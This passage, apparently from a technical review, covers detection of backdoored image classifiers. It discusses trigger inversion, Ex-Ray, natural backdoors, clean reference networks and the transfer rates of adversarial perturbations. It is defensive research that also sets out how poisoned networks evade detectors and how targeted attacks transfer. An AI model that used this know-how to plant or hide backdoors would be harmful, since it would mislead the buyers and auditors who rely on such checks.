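| TrojAI round 4, polygons | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 |
| TrojAI round 4, filters | 331 → 242 of 361 | 376 → 46 of 504 |
| ImageNet, patches | 7 → 7 of 7 | 7 → 0 of 17 |

Ex-Ray removed between 78% and 100% of the false alarms. It also wrongly cleared as many as 30% of the poisoned networks that ABS had correctly flagged. Liu and colleagues call this a small increase in false negatives, which understates the problem for a defender mainly worried about deploying a poisoned network. The tradeoff looks better to a buyer who expects most networks to be clean. If one network in a hundred is poisoned, then at the error rates for round 2 polygons, about 2% of the networks flagged by ABS alone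 would be poisoned, compared with about 17% of those still flagged after Ex-Ray.

Simpler comparisons did less well. One measured the distance between the activations of the stamped images and those of the target class. On the round 2 polygons, it caught 188 poisoned networks but left 93 false alarms, while Ex-Ray caught 198 and left 19. ABS combined with Ex-Ray also led the TrojAI rankings in rounds 2 and 4, where the organisers tested it on networks whose status they had kept secret. These rankings are better evidence than the table because the researchers could not adjust their settings to fit the answers.

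Natural triggers also seem harder to remove than injected ones, which is another reason to distinguish the two. In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues retrained each of five clean and five poisoned CIFAR-10 networks to ignore the patterns found in it, then searched again. The average pattern grew from 19 to 97 pixels in the poisoned networks but only from 25.8 to 60.2 in the clean ones, which also lost more accuracy. Presumably, a network relies on the same features that form its natural triggers to classify ordinary images.

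### The problem of adversarial noise

Ex-Ray divides candidate triggers into those that use the natural differences between two classes and those that use something else. A planted trigger normally belongs to the second group, but adversarial noise might too, because the method doesn't check whether anyone planted the unusual features.

Liu and colleagues describe a failure of this kind in a clean network. Two of the network's classes were so similar that even their central symbols looked alike, and a small, arbitrary change was enough to turn one into the other. Because that change need not resemble anything that separates the classes, Ex-Ray did not classify the pattern as harmless.

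In another case, Liu and colleagues searched a clean face recogniser for a pattern that would make it identify George H. W. Bush as his son, George W. Bush. The pattern they found was noisy and looked as meaningless to people as the one from a poisoned version of the network. But the features it changed were a subset of those that distinguished the two men in clean photographs, so Ex-Ray correctly classed it as natural.

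The second case fits Zhang and colleagues' account of universal perturbations. If noise that pushes inputs towards a label usually works by adding that label's features, Ex-Ray should reject much of it as a false alarm. Two examples can't show which outcome is more common, and the counts in the table don't separate noise from recognisable pieces of the target class. Ex-Ray may have greatly reduced false alarms because it handles both, or because noise was rare among the candidates. The second explanation is plausible for the TrojAI polygons, since the organisers had used very similar signs and ABS was looking for compact patches.

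Ex-Ray can also mistake a poisoned network for a clean one. In one poisoned TrojAI network, the victim and target signs differed mainly in whether their borders were red or white, and the planted trigger was a red polygon. The trigger's features overlapped with the natural difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray classified the network as clean.

### How common these patterns are

The TrojAI networks were test cases with artificial images, so they are weak evidence about the networks people download. Tao, Wang and colleagues examined 56 normally trained networks from public sources: 40 that classify images, 14 that classify text and two that analyse computer code. They found 315 of what they call natural backdoors, with at least one in every network. Existing scanners found far fewer, all of them patches: 24 with Neural Cleanse, 53 with ABS and 65 with DualTanh.

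Tao, Wang and colleagues took known backdoor attacks and searched clean networks for patterns of the same type that were no larger than the planted versions. On 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks, they tried five or six target labels per network and recorded the best success rate. These rates averaged 88.31% for patches and 86.39% for transparent overlays. The average for slight warping of the image was only 31.50%, so they concluded that this type of backdoor has no natural counterpart.

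Some of the 315 would worry a defender more than others. The highest average, 99.95%, was for "composite" patterns, which replace half of the image with half of a picture from another class. The researchers say this result is unsurprising. Their formal definition requires that a person would still recognise the original class, but in practice they limit the size of the change instead, and that limit is a weak substitute when half of the picture is replaced. The results for patches are more relevant to trigger inversion, and they are high enough to show that finding one small, effective pattern is poor evidence of poisoning.

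One experiment suggests that planted and natural patterns behave differently when a defender mixes the stamped image with other images. STRIP, a method for catching trigger images as they arrive, relies on planted triggers still working in such mixtures. It worked acceptably against natural universal patches on only 3 of 20 clean ImageNet networks. Tao, Wang and colleagues explain that a natural pattern uses ordinary features, which the features of the added images obscure.

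Tao, Wang and colleagues also tested where the natural patterns come from. They optimised patterns to work on three CIFAR-10 networks at once, then tried them on five others with different designs. Most still succeeded more than 70% of the time, although one type worked only about half the time on some networks. Since the networks were all trained on the same dataset, they take this as evidence that the data is an important cause. Optimising on three networks favours patterns that also work on others, so a pattern found in a single suspect network may be less likely to work on a clean network trained on the same data.

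## How does a clean reference classifier tell the two apart?

A clean reference classifier $g$ performs the same task as the suspect network $f$, but the defender believes $g$ has not been poisoned. A planted trigger should have little effect on $g$, because the attacker didn't tamper with its training, while an adversarial perturbation may exploit a weakness that both networks share. A pattern that fools only $f$ therefore looks like a planted trigger, and one that fools both networks looks like an ordinary adversarial perturbation.

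Defenders can use a reference in four ways.

| Use | What the defender does | What it should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate test | Runs trigger inversion on $f$, then tries the finished pattern on $g$ | Whether this pattern is a trigger |
| Penalised search | Includes $g$ in the search and penalises patterns that fool it | A pattern that is more likely to be the trigger |
| Calibration | Measures many clean networks to learn which scores are normal | Whether $f$ is unusual |
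| Probing | Computes attacks on $g$, then tries them on $f$ | Whether $f$ is unusually easy to fool |

Published methods for the candidate test and the penalised search seem rare. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning attacks and defences, treats how to verify that a reconstructed pattern is a trigger as an open question. It notes that many techniques rely on a trigger reliably changing the output, but a universal perturbation can do that too. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) presents a method that combines the candidate test with the penalised search.

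### What the candidate test is worth

Suppose that an adversarial perturbation found on $f$ also works on $g$ with probability $\tau$, and that a planted trigger works on $g$ with probability $\beta$. If the candidate fails on $g$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{trigger}\mid\text{fails})}{P(\text{perturbation}\mid\text{fails})}=\frac{1-\beta}{1-\tau}\times\frac{P(\text{trigger})}{P(\text{perturbation})}$$

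The last fraction is the odds before the test. If the candidate works on $g$, $\beta/\tau$ replaces $(1-\beta)/(1-\tau)$ in the formula.

The following numbers are illustrative, not measured. They assume even odds before the test and $\beta=0.05$, which means that one trigger in twenty also works on the clean network.

| $\tau$ | Chance of a trigger if the pattern fails on $g$ | Chance of a trigger if it works on $g$ |
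|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 33% |

With $\tau=0.9$, either result is informative. With $\tau=0.1$, a failure on $g$ is almost no evidence of a trigger, because adversarial perturbations nearly always fail there too. A success is still some evidence against a trigger, but it happens in only 7.5% of tests. The test's value therefore depends mainly on how often adversarial perturbations transfer between networks, which varies greatly with how the search produces them.

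If $\tau$ equals $\beta$, the test can't tell the two apart. If $\beta$ is larger than $\tau$, which could happen if the attacker's trigger also fools clean networks, a failure on $g$ is evidence against a trigger.

The chance that a candidate failing on $g$ is a trigger also depends on how common triggers are among the candidates. A search on a clean network still returns a pattern for every label, so most candidates in practice are probably not triggers. If only one in twenty is a trigger, a failure on $g$ raises the chance from 5% to 33%, even with $\tau=0.9$. At 33%, it makes more sense to inspect the network further than to reject it.

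The calculation also treats "works on $g$" as a yes-or-no result, but the defender sees a success rate. A pattern that sends 95% of images to the target label on $f$ might send 30% there on $g$. The defender has to choose a cutoff, and both $\tau$ and $\beta$ depend on that cutoff and on what counts as success. If the defender counted every wrong label on $g$, even Gu and colleagues' yellow square would have some effect. Counting only the target label avoids much of this problem.

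### Why more references add less than they seem to

At $\tau=0.5$, one failure gives a 66% chance of a trigger. If three references behaved independently, three failures would each multiply the odds by 1.9, raising the chance to 87%.

However, references trained on the same data with the same design are not independent. Suppose half of all perturbations exploit weaknesses that every such network has, and the other half exploit quirks of $f$ alone. The average rate at which perturbations work on a reference is still 0.5. But a perturbation that fails on one reference must be specific to $f$, so it will also fail on the other two. If triggers likewise work on all the references or on none, three failures provide no more evidence than one, and the chance stays at 66%.

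Real references probably fall between these two cases. Varying their design and training should help, as long as perturbations still transfer to each of them reasonably often. But no number of clean references can distinguish a trigger from noise that relies only on quirks of $f$, because both fail on all of them.

### Adding the reference to the search

Instead of waiting for a finished candidate, the defender can include $g$ in the optimisation:

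$$\min_{\delta}\ L(f,x+\delta,c)+\lambda\,L(g,x+\delta,y)+\mu\,\|\delta\|$$

This loss is averaged over the defender's clean images. The first term is small when $f$ gives the target label $c$, and the second is small when $g$ still gives the true label $y$. The third limits the size of the pattern, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the balance between the terms.

The Neural Cleanse objective has no term for the clean reference classifier $g$. Adding one penalizes perturbations that fool both $g$ and the poisoned network, so fewer perturbations score as well as the planted trigger.

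Lukas and Kerschbaum use a repaired copy of the suspect network as $g$. They assume that the defender has a small set of trusted images, too few to train an accurate network from scratch. They fine-tune a copy of $f$ on these images, pushing its internal representation of each class away from the original's while keeping its weights close to the original weights. Training on the trusted images preserves the copy's ordinary behaviour but does not reinforce the backdoor.

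In principle, a repaired copy of $f$ is close to an ideal reference. Lukas and Kerschbaum expect many of the same universal perturbations to fool both models because they are so similar, so $\tau$ should be high. If the repair succeeded, the trigger no longer works on the copy, so $\beta$ is low.

For each label, their search adds the loss of $f$ for the target label to the copy's loss for the true label, with equal weight. It has no size term. They then compare the pattern's effects on the two networks, and the highest score among all labels becomes the score for $f$. (Their description implies a difference between two success rates. The printed algorithm instead subtracts the copy's accuracy on the stamped images, which would give an ideal trigger a score near zero, so this is presumably a slip.)

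They report how well this score separates poisoned from clean networks as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Type of trigger | AUC on CIFAR-10 | AUC on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Patch, with only some stamped images relabelled | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Blended pattern, with only some stamped images relabelled | 0.65 | 0.95 |
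| Reflections | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Slight warping | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Adversarially crafted pattern | 0.68 | 0.55 |

The ImageNet results are impressive for four of the six triggers, although the researchers trained only three networks per setting in their main ImageNet detection experiment. On CIFAR-10, even a simple patch with a 100% success rate gives an AUC of only 0.76. With patch triggers, the method beat Neural Cleanse at every number of poisoned images the researchers tried. But besides the penalty, the method also uses a different score and has no size term, so the comparison doesn't show how much the penalty contributes.

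The warping trigger is hard to detect on ImageNet partly because it succeeds only 20% of the time. The adversarially crafted trigger succeeds 46% of the time but is even harder to detect, probably because the search doesn't find it. It would also be hard to detect if it fooled the repaired copy, but after the repair it worked on at most 7% of images.

### Noise that the penalty lets through

The penalty selects for patterns that make $f$ misclassify inputs but not $g$. These include triggers, but also any adversarial noise specific to $f$. The search removes only the perturbations that a candidate test could have caught anyway.

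The earlier linear example shows how this can happen between two clean networks. Each has 3,072 inputs, and suppose every weight has an absolute value of 0.01. The weights of $f$ and $g$ have the same sign for three quarters of the inputs and opposite signs for the rest. If every input may change by at most 8/255, an ordinary attack on $f$ raises its score for the target label by 0.96. The same attack raises the score of $g$ by 0.48, because a quarter of the changes lower that score.

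A penalised search can do better. It changes the 768 inputs where the signs differ and another 768 where they agree, always in the direction that raises the score of $f$. In $g$ the effects of the two groups cancel out. The score of $f$ therefore rises by 0.48 while that of $g$ doesn't change, even though both networks are clean. The penalty halves the strength of the attack but doesn't prevent it, and doubling the size limit restores the full 0.96.

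In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) did much the same with real networks, but for a different purpose. Ilyas and colleagues had argued that adversarial perturbations contain real features of the data that people don't notice. Nakkiran wanted to show that some contain no such features and only exploit flaws in one network. An ordinary attack that makes a network classify a dog as a plane may make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran tried to avoid adding such features by requiring that other networks still recognise the dog.

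The suspect network in this setup is an ordinary ResNet18, a common image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Nobody poisoned it. Nakkiran trained ten more from different random starting weights and minimised

$$L(f,x+\delta,c)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(g_i,x+\delta,y)$$

within a fixed size limit, using ten steps of PGD. This is the penalised search with ten references, $\lambda=1$ and a cap in place of the size term. Nakkiran then tested the perturbations on a newly trained ResNet18 that had played no part in the search, and counted only changes to the chosen target label.

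| Size limit and method | Success on $f$ | Success on the new network |
|---|---|---|
| Each input changes by at most 8/255, ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Same limit, with the penalty | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Overall change of at most 2.5 (Euclidean length), ordinary PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Same limit, with the penalty | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The attack on $f$ weakened by about one percentage point or less, while its effect on the new network almost disappeared. A defender who applied the candidate test to these perturbations would have concluded that someone had planted them.

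Holding back a fresh reference for the final test wouldn't have helped either. If $\tau$ is 0.008, the figure for the first size limit, and $\beta$ is 0.05, a failure on the fresh network leaves the chance of a trigger at about 49%, from a starting point of 50%. With ordinary PGD and its 52.1%, the same result would have raised the chance to 66%. (A search with only one reference might produce patterns that spare that network and no other, and then a fresh reference would be more useful. Nakkiran did not test that.)

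Nakkiran also tested whether the perturbations contained anything useful by altering each CIFAR-10 training image so that $f$ would classify it as the next class on the list, giving it that class's label, and training a new network on the results. With ordinary PGD under the 8/255 limit, the new network scored 23.7% on normal test images with their true labels, well above the 10% expected from guessing. It had evidently learned something about the real classes from the perturbations, even though the training images looked mislabelled to people. With the penalised perturbations, the new network scored only 2.5% and gave 75.9% of the normal test images the label of the next class. It had learned to label images by what a person would see in them, so it gave dogs the label of the class after dogs, as in the training set. The results under the other size limit were similar.

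Nakkiran also shows how such flaws can arise. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slightly noisy pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can solve this and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet18 trained on 10,000 of these images was still robust after one pass through the data. Once it had trained long enough to match 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. So a network can acquire serious weaknesses by memorising errors in its training set, without an attacker and without any corresponding feature in the data.

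Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result. They replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial perturbations come from useful features, and that the lack of transfer supported their view that perturbations transfer when they contain such features. Both sides therefore agree that clean networks have adversarial perturbations that don't transfer and that a search designed to find them can do so, which is the point that matters to a defender.

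Nakkiran computed a separate perturbation for each image, whereas trigger inversion needs one pattern that works on nearly all of them. That is a much stricter requirement, so a universal pattern that fools $f$ but not other networks may be harder to find, especially as a small patch. The experiment shows that the penalty can't rule out adversarial noise in general, but not how often a defender searching for a trigger would mistake such noise for one. Lukas and Kerschbaum's modest results on CIFAR-10 are what one would expect if the search often finds such universal patterns in clean networks, but they could have other causes. Their much better results on ImageNet suggest that the problem isn't always serious.

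A defender who uses the penalty should therefore look mainly at whether the pattern found is smaller or more effective than those the same search finds in clean networks. Whether the search finds a pattern that leaves $g$'s predictions unchanged should carry little weight.

### Learning what is normal from many networks

That comparison requires a collection of clean networks. According to Gao and colleagues, Neural Cleanse itself needs reference networks to set a general threshold, which doesn't suit a buyer who has outsourced the training. Some later detectors require far more networks. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (2020) describes training hundreds of clean and poisoned networks for each dataset, then optimising a small set of test images together with a classifier that uses each network's outputs to classify it as clean or poisoned.

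A smaller collection of networks can be enough if they closely match the suspect one. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) imagine a consumer protection authority that orders a network from a training service to check whether the service plants backdoors. The authority chooses the training data and knows the exact training procedure, so it can train its own clean and poisoned versions, fewer than 30 in all. The backdoors respond to a whole kind of natural image outside the normal task, such as images of a landmark or a style of clothing, rather than to a fixed pattern.

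The authority measures how far the suspect network's behaviour is from that of each clean network, and takes the median distance as the suspect's score. It sets the threshold that maximises Youden's J on its own collection, where it knows which networks are poisoned. Youden's J is the share of poisoned networks caught plus the share of clean networks passed, minus 1. In the most reliable version, the authority asks the service to train the network to resist adversarial examples, then compares networks on images generated to be as far as possible from normal ones. Berta and colleagues report that this often separates clean from poisoned networks completely.

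The authority needs to compare the service's network with a collection of clean networks, because comparing it with only one wouldn't show how much difference is normal. Parallel computation and rounding make it impractical or impossible for the service to reproduce a training run exactly, which also gives a dishonest service room to hide poisoning. Berta and colleagues cite an earlier finding that changing only the random starting weights can greatly change the boundaries between classes. Two clean networks will therefore classify many unusual inputs differently.

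Such a collection could also make the candidate test more informative. The defender could estimate $\tau$ for a given search by running it on each clean network and counting how many of the patterns it finds work on the others. The poisoned networks would give an estimate of $\beta$, at least for the kinds of trigger they contain.

### Attacking the reference to probe the suspect

In *Attack To Defend* (2024), Fares and Nandakumar reverse the direction of the transfer by computing adversarial perturbations on a clean reference classifier and applying them to the suspect network. They hypothesize that a poisoned network is easier to fool because the backdoor provides an extra path to a wrong label.

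They measure how sensitive a network is to an attack by the share of its accuracy that the attack destroys:

$$S=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{attacked}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

A network whose accuracy falls from 94% to 30% has a sensitivity of 0.68. Dividing the drop by the clean accuracy keeps a poor classifier from looking robust merely because it has less accuracy to lose.

The defender first trains a reference classifier on a small clean set, by default a ResNet-18 on 2% of the original training data (1,000 images for CIFAR-10). The defender then attacks the reference with PGD, raising the perturbation size limit until the reference's sensitivity is at least 0.99, and keeps the images attacked at that limit. Next, the defender measures the suspect network's sensitivity by running it on the same images with and without the perturbations. If the sensitivity is above a threshold, usually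 between 0.6 and 0.7, the defender treats the network as poisoned. The method needs at least 100 images for the attack and access to the suspect network's predictions, but not its weights.

Fares and Nandakumar tested the method on 50 clean networks per dataset and on networks poisoned in up to seven ways, including patches, blended patterns, warping and triggers that differ from image to image. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their method was 86.6% to 100% accurate, depending on the attack, compared with 50% to 90% for Neural Cleanse. Their method scored 95% to 100% on German traffic signs and 94.6% to 100% on handwritten digits. On chest X-rays, it scored 80%, 87.5% and 100% against three attacks.

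The design of the reference made little difference. Across every pairing of three convolutional designs as reference and suspect, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 92.8% and 97.9%. The researchers say more tests are needed with other kinds of network, such as vision transformers.

These accuracy figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Fares and Nandakumar chose the threshold that produced the fewest false alarms, apparently on the networks they were testing, and a defender with a single suspect network can't do that. The false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 was 6.8% in the tests with patches and blended patterns but zero in the other five. The poisoning method doesn't affect clean networks, so either the threshold or the set of clean networks must have changed between tests. The results for image-specific triggers on CIFAR-10 are also inconsistent, because a detector that catches 90%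 of poisoned networks with no false alarms must have an AUC of at least 0.90, but the reported AUC is 0.862.

The evidence for the hypothesis is also indirect. Fares and Nandakumar recorded which neurons changed most when they added the trigger to an image, and which changed most when they attacked the same image with an adversarial perturbation. The two sets overlapped more in poisoned networks than in clean ones, so the attack seems to use the backdoor's path. But they computed these attacks on the poisoned network itself. The detection method computes them on a clean reference classifier, and the experiment doesn't show why those attacks should use the path too.

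An attacker might try to make the poisoned network resistant to adversarial perturbations. When Fares and Nandakumar did this, the trigger's success rate dropped substantially, and they concluded that the two goals conflict. Other work suggests that the conflict is limited, since some of the adversarially trained TrojAI networks were poisoned, and Berta and colleagues detect backdoors in networks trained that way. The threshold could misclassify such a poisoned network, or a clean one that is unusually vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

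Probing tests whether a network has a backdoor. A defender can't use it to determine whether a suspicious pattern is the trigger, but the method also doesn't need to find the trigger, so it avoids the problem of a search drifting away from the trigger.

### Where a clean reference comes from

A second network downloaded as a reference may also have a backdoor. If the two networks have unrelated backdoors, the candidate test may still work, because the trigger for one shouldn't activate the other. But if both networks learned the same trigger, the pattern works on both and looks like an ordinary weakness. This could happen because many networks learn from the same images on the web, and Lukas and Kerschbaum mention a demonstration in which 400 poisoned pairs among 400 million were enough to plant a backdoor in CLIP.

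Even a small risk that $g$ contains the same backdoor matters. In the earlier calculation with $\tau=0.9$, a pattern that worked on $g$ had a 5% chance of being a trigger. If there is a 10% chance that $g$ contains the backdoor, $\beta$ rises from 0.05 to 0.145, and the chance that the pattern is a trigger rises to 14%.

Using a repaired copy of the suspect network as the reference has a similar weakness, because the repair may be incomplete. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) considers attackers who query a repaired network to find changes that reactivate what is left of the backdoor. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023), a related repair method, searches for perturbations that fool both the poisoned network and the copy under repair, then trains the copy to classify the perturbed images correctly, or at least differently from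 the poisoned network. It treats a pattern that fools both networks as a possible remnant of the backdoor, whereas the candidate test treats it as harmless, and either could be right when the reference is only partly repaired.

Training a reference on different data avoids shared poisoning but can make a natural trigger look planted. For example, if cows always stood on grass in the supplier's training images but not in the reference's, a patch of grass might fool $f$ but not $g$. Adversarial noise may also transfer less, which makes a perturbation's failure to fool $g$ less informative. Fares and Nandakumar found only a slight loss of accuracy when the clean images came from outside the original training set, but those images followed the same distribution.

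The defender could train a reference on suitable trusted data, but anyone with enough of it to train a good classifier could use that classifier and discard the suspect network. This objection doesn't apply to Berta and colleagues' authority, which wants to know whether the service is honest and has no use for the network. The objection is also weaker when training requires a lot of computation. According to Lukas and Kerschbaum, training even the smallest versions of CLIP takes tens of hours on hundreds of processors, while their repair method needs only a small fraction of the original data.

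The best reply for an ordinary buyer is that a reference can be much worse than the product. Fares and Nandakumar's reference, trained on 2% of the data, is good enough for probing, but their results don't show that it would also work for the candidate test, where the pattern has to transfer from $f$ to $g$. A reference trained on 1,000 images may have quite different weak points from a product trained on 50,000. If so, adversarial noise from $f$ would often fail on $g$ for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

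## When do adversarial perturbations transfer between networks, and when do they not?

A clean reference classifier can expose an adversarial perturbation only if the perturbation fools the reference too. Published transfer rates range from under 1% to over 90%, even for perturbations that fool the original network on practically every image. The rate depends on the design and training of both networks and on the method used to find the perturbation.

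Backdoor triggers are usually targeted, so a defender should look at targeted transfer rates, which are usually much lower than the untargeted rates that many studies report.

### Why perturbations transfer

The main explanation for transfer is that networks trained on similar data learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues made this argument in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Some patterns in images help to predict the label, but people don't notice them and a small change can reverse them. A network trained for accuracy will use these patterns anyway, and if two networks use the same one, a perturbation that reverses it fools both.

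They tested this by training five network designs on images with perturbations made for a ResNet-50, each labelled with its perturbation's target class. A design could do well on normal test images only by learning the features in the perturbations. Consistent with the hypothesis, designs that learned more from these images were also easier to fool with perturbations made for the ResNet-50. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that these fragile features are entangled with the ones people recognise, and uses this to produce targeted perturbations that transfer well.

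The same idea has a simple mathematical form. Write $\nabla_f$ for the gradient of $f$'s loss, which records how fast the loss rises as each pixel changes, and $\nabla_g$ for the gradient of $g$'s loss. A step of length $\varepsilon$ along $\nabla_f$ raises $f$'s loss fastest. If $g$ is roughly linear near the image, the same step changes $g$'s loss by

$$\Delta L_g\approx\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_f\cdot\nabla_g}{\|\nabla_f\|}=\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_g\|\cos(\nabla_f,\nabla_g)$$

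The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and negative if the step lowers $g$'s loss. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies both the alignment of the gradients and the size of the second network's gradient as causes of transfer, and connects that size to the second network's complexity. A network whose output changes steeply with its input is easier to fool with a perturbation made on another network.

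In the earlier linear example, the weights of the two clean networks agreed in sign for three quarters of the inputs. The cosine was therefore 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5, which is why the attack had half as much effect on $g$ as on $f$. Two random directions in a space of 3,072 inputs typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.02, so even a modest alignment means the networks have learned something in common.

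### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how many adversarial directions two networks share. A perturbation can change the label without following the gradient exactly. If a fraction $a$ of the effect of an equally large step along the gradient is enough, up to $1/a^2$ mutually perpendicular directions can change the label. With $a=1/5$, that is up to 25 directions. Allowing larger perturbations lowers the fraction needed and so increases the number of directions.

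In a test on handwritten digits with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 5, an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions changed the label given by a fully connected network, and 24.87 of these also worked on a deeper network. Random perturbations from the space that the directions span fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. Between two convolutional networks, only 2.24 of 15.18 directions transferred, although random perturbations from the space still fooled the second network 63% of the time. All of these rates are for untargeted attacks.

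Tramèr and colleagues measured how far an image has to move before the predicted label changes. In the adversarial direction, the average distance to the first network's boundary was 1.64, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. A perturbation a little longer than the minimum needed to cross the first boundary will therefore usually cross both.

A perturbation that barely works on the first network has no such margin. One of their methods searched only the region around the image where the first network is exactly linear, which can produce smaller perturbations. Only 17% of these transferred, compared with 95% for a single full-length gradient step. This could be a problem for the reference test, because trigger inversion penalises size and so favours patterns that barely work. Such patterns may transfer less often than the perturbations in most transfer studies, which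 are as large as the size limit allows.

Some perturbations transfer because of the data alone. On the task of telling 3s from 7s, Tramèr and colleagues computed the average image of each class and moved every test image a distance of 4 towards the other class's average. This change, which requires no network to compute, reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier from 98.2% to 39% and that of a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network's accuracy fell less, from 99.9% to 76%. Some of the altered images contained a faint "ghost" of a digit, so this perturbation has something in common with a natural trigger.

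### Data on which transfer breaks down

Two accurate but vulnerable networks don't necessarily share their weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by comparing a linear classifier with a quadratic one, which can also use the products of pairs of pixels. On ordinary images of 3s and 7s, both classifiers were more than 98% accurate, and perturbations transferred between them more than 60% of the time.

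The researchers then altered two central pixels in every image so that they had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. The sign of their product now identified the digit every time. The quadratic classifier learned to use this product, but a linear classifier can't compute it and kept relying on the digit's shape.

Small perturbations still fooled each classifier, but they no longer transferred. Ordinary perturbations fooled the linear classifier, and changes to the two central pixels fooled the quadratic one. An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both classifiers.

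This dataset is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset has the same property. But it shows that transfer depends on which features the networks learn, and that networks with similar accuracy can learn different features. Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations suggest that networks trained on real photographs also have some weaknesses they don't share.

### Targeted perturbations transfer less often

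A perturbation can make $g$ give a wrong label just by pushing the image out of its true class, but making $g$ give a particular label requires raising that label's score above those of the other 999 ImageNet classes. When the gradients of $f$ and $g$ are only partly aligned, the perturbation may push the image out of its true class in $g$ but towards a label other than the intended one.

Untargeted perturbations tend to transfer between networks more readily than targeted ones. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that untargeted perturbations transferred between ImageNet networks, but few targeted ones did with existing methods. Optimising against several networks at once made a large share of targeted ones transfer. In the *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), one team's untargeted attack fooled many undefended networks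 at rates close to or above 90%, but the team concluded that its targeted attack did not transfer well. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) calls targeted transfer "abysmally lower" and notes that many studies therefore report only untargeted rates.

The method in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) achieved a targeted transfer rate of 47.07% from a VGG19 network to a ResNet50. The paper reports that this is 175% and 771% better than the best earlier methods of two kinds, which implies that those methods reached about 17% and 5%.

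The best methods have improved a lot since then. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared more than a hundred attacks under the same conditions. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and let each pixel change by up to 16 levels out of 255. By default, they computed the perturbations on a ResNet-50 and tested them on other networks. They ran several methods both with and without a target label, which gives a fairly direct comparison of the two settings.

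| Method | VGG-16, any wrong label | VGG-16, target label | ViT, any wrong label | ViT, target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STM | 90.2% | 14.9% | 56.7% | 3.4% |
| DeCoWA | 98.7% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 7.2% |
| BSR | 96.8% | 27.2% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| L2T | 95.1% | 80.5% | 63.2% | 41.5% |

VGG-16 is a convolutional network and ViT is a vision transformer. Three of the methods lose most of their transfer when the attack is targeted, meaning it has to produce a particular label. L2T, which learns which combinations of image transformations to apply during the search, keeps much more of it. A shorter search doesn't explain this drop, because the targeted searches ran for 300 steps and the untargeted ones for only 10.

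A defender therefore can't assume that targeted noise will fail on the reference network, as older results suggest, or that it will succeed because untargeted transfer rates are high.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, while a vision transformer divides the image into patches and compares them with one another. The two can reach similar accuracy in different ways, so they might share fewer weaknesses. The table gives the targeted rates that Wang and colleagues report for three methods, all starting from ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

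| Network tested | SU | Everywhere | L2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the source) | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| VGG-16 | 6.2% | 64.2% | 80.5% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 7.0% | 72.7% | 88.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 2.8% | 44.5% | 79.4% |
| ViT | 0.9% | 23.0% | 41.5% |
| PiT | 2.7% | 46.0% | 75.3% |
| Swin | 4.3% | 54.7% | 84.3% |
| Visformer | 13.6% | 72.6% | 93.6% |

VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 are convolutional, and the last four are transformers. SU and L2T both succeed on every image in the source network. On the seven other networks, however, SU averages about 5% and L2T about 78%. The success rate on $f$ therefore says almost nothing about how well a perturbation will transfer. (Wang and colleagues describe Everywhere as the best of these targeted attacks, but L2T did better on every network in the table.)

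All three methods transfer least well to ViT. The other transformers differ less from the convolutional networks. Visformer, which combines convolutional and transformer layers, has the highest rate of any network except the source for SU and L2T, and is practically level with MobileNet-v2 for Everywhere. L2T also works better on Swin than on Inception-v3. *AIM* (2025) reports that earlier targeted methods had a negligible effect on vision transformers. Wang and colleagues tested the method from that paper, and it reached 12.2% on ViT and 51.6% on VGG-16.

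Perturbations seem to transfer more easily from transformers to convolutional networks than the other way. In the untargeted tests, a method called ATT, starting from ViT, fooled the four convolutional networks 61.1% to 79.7% of the time and the three other transformers 68.3% to 81.6% of the time. BPA, a comparable method for convolutional networks, started from the ResNet-50 and reached 84.9% to 96.9% on the other convolutional networks, but only 41.4% on ViT. The comparison isn't clean because the methods differ, but it suggests that a convolutional reference may be more useful for a suspect transformer than a transformer reference is for a suspect convolutional network.

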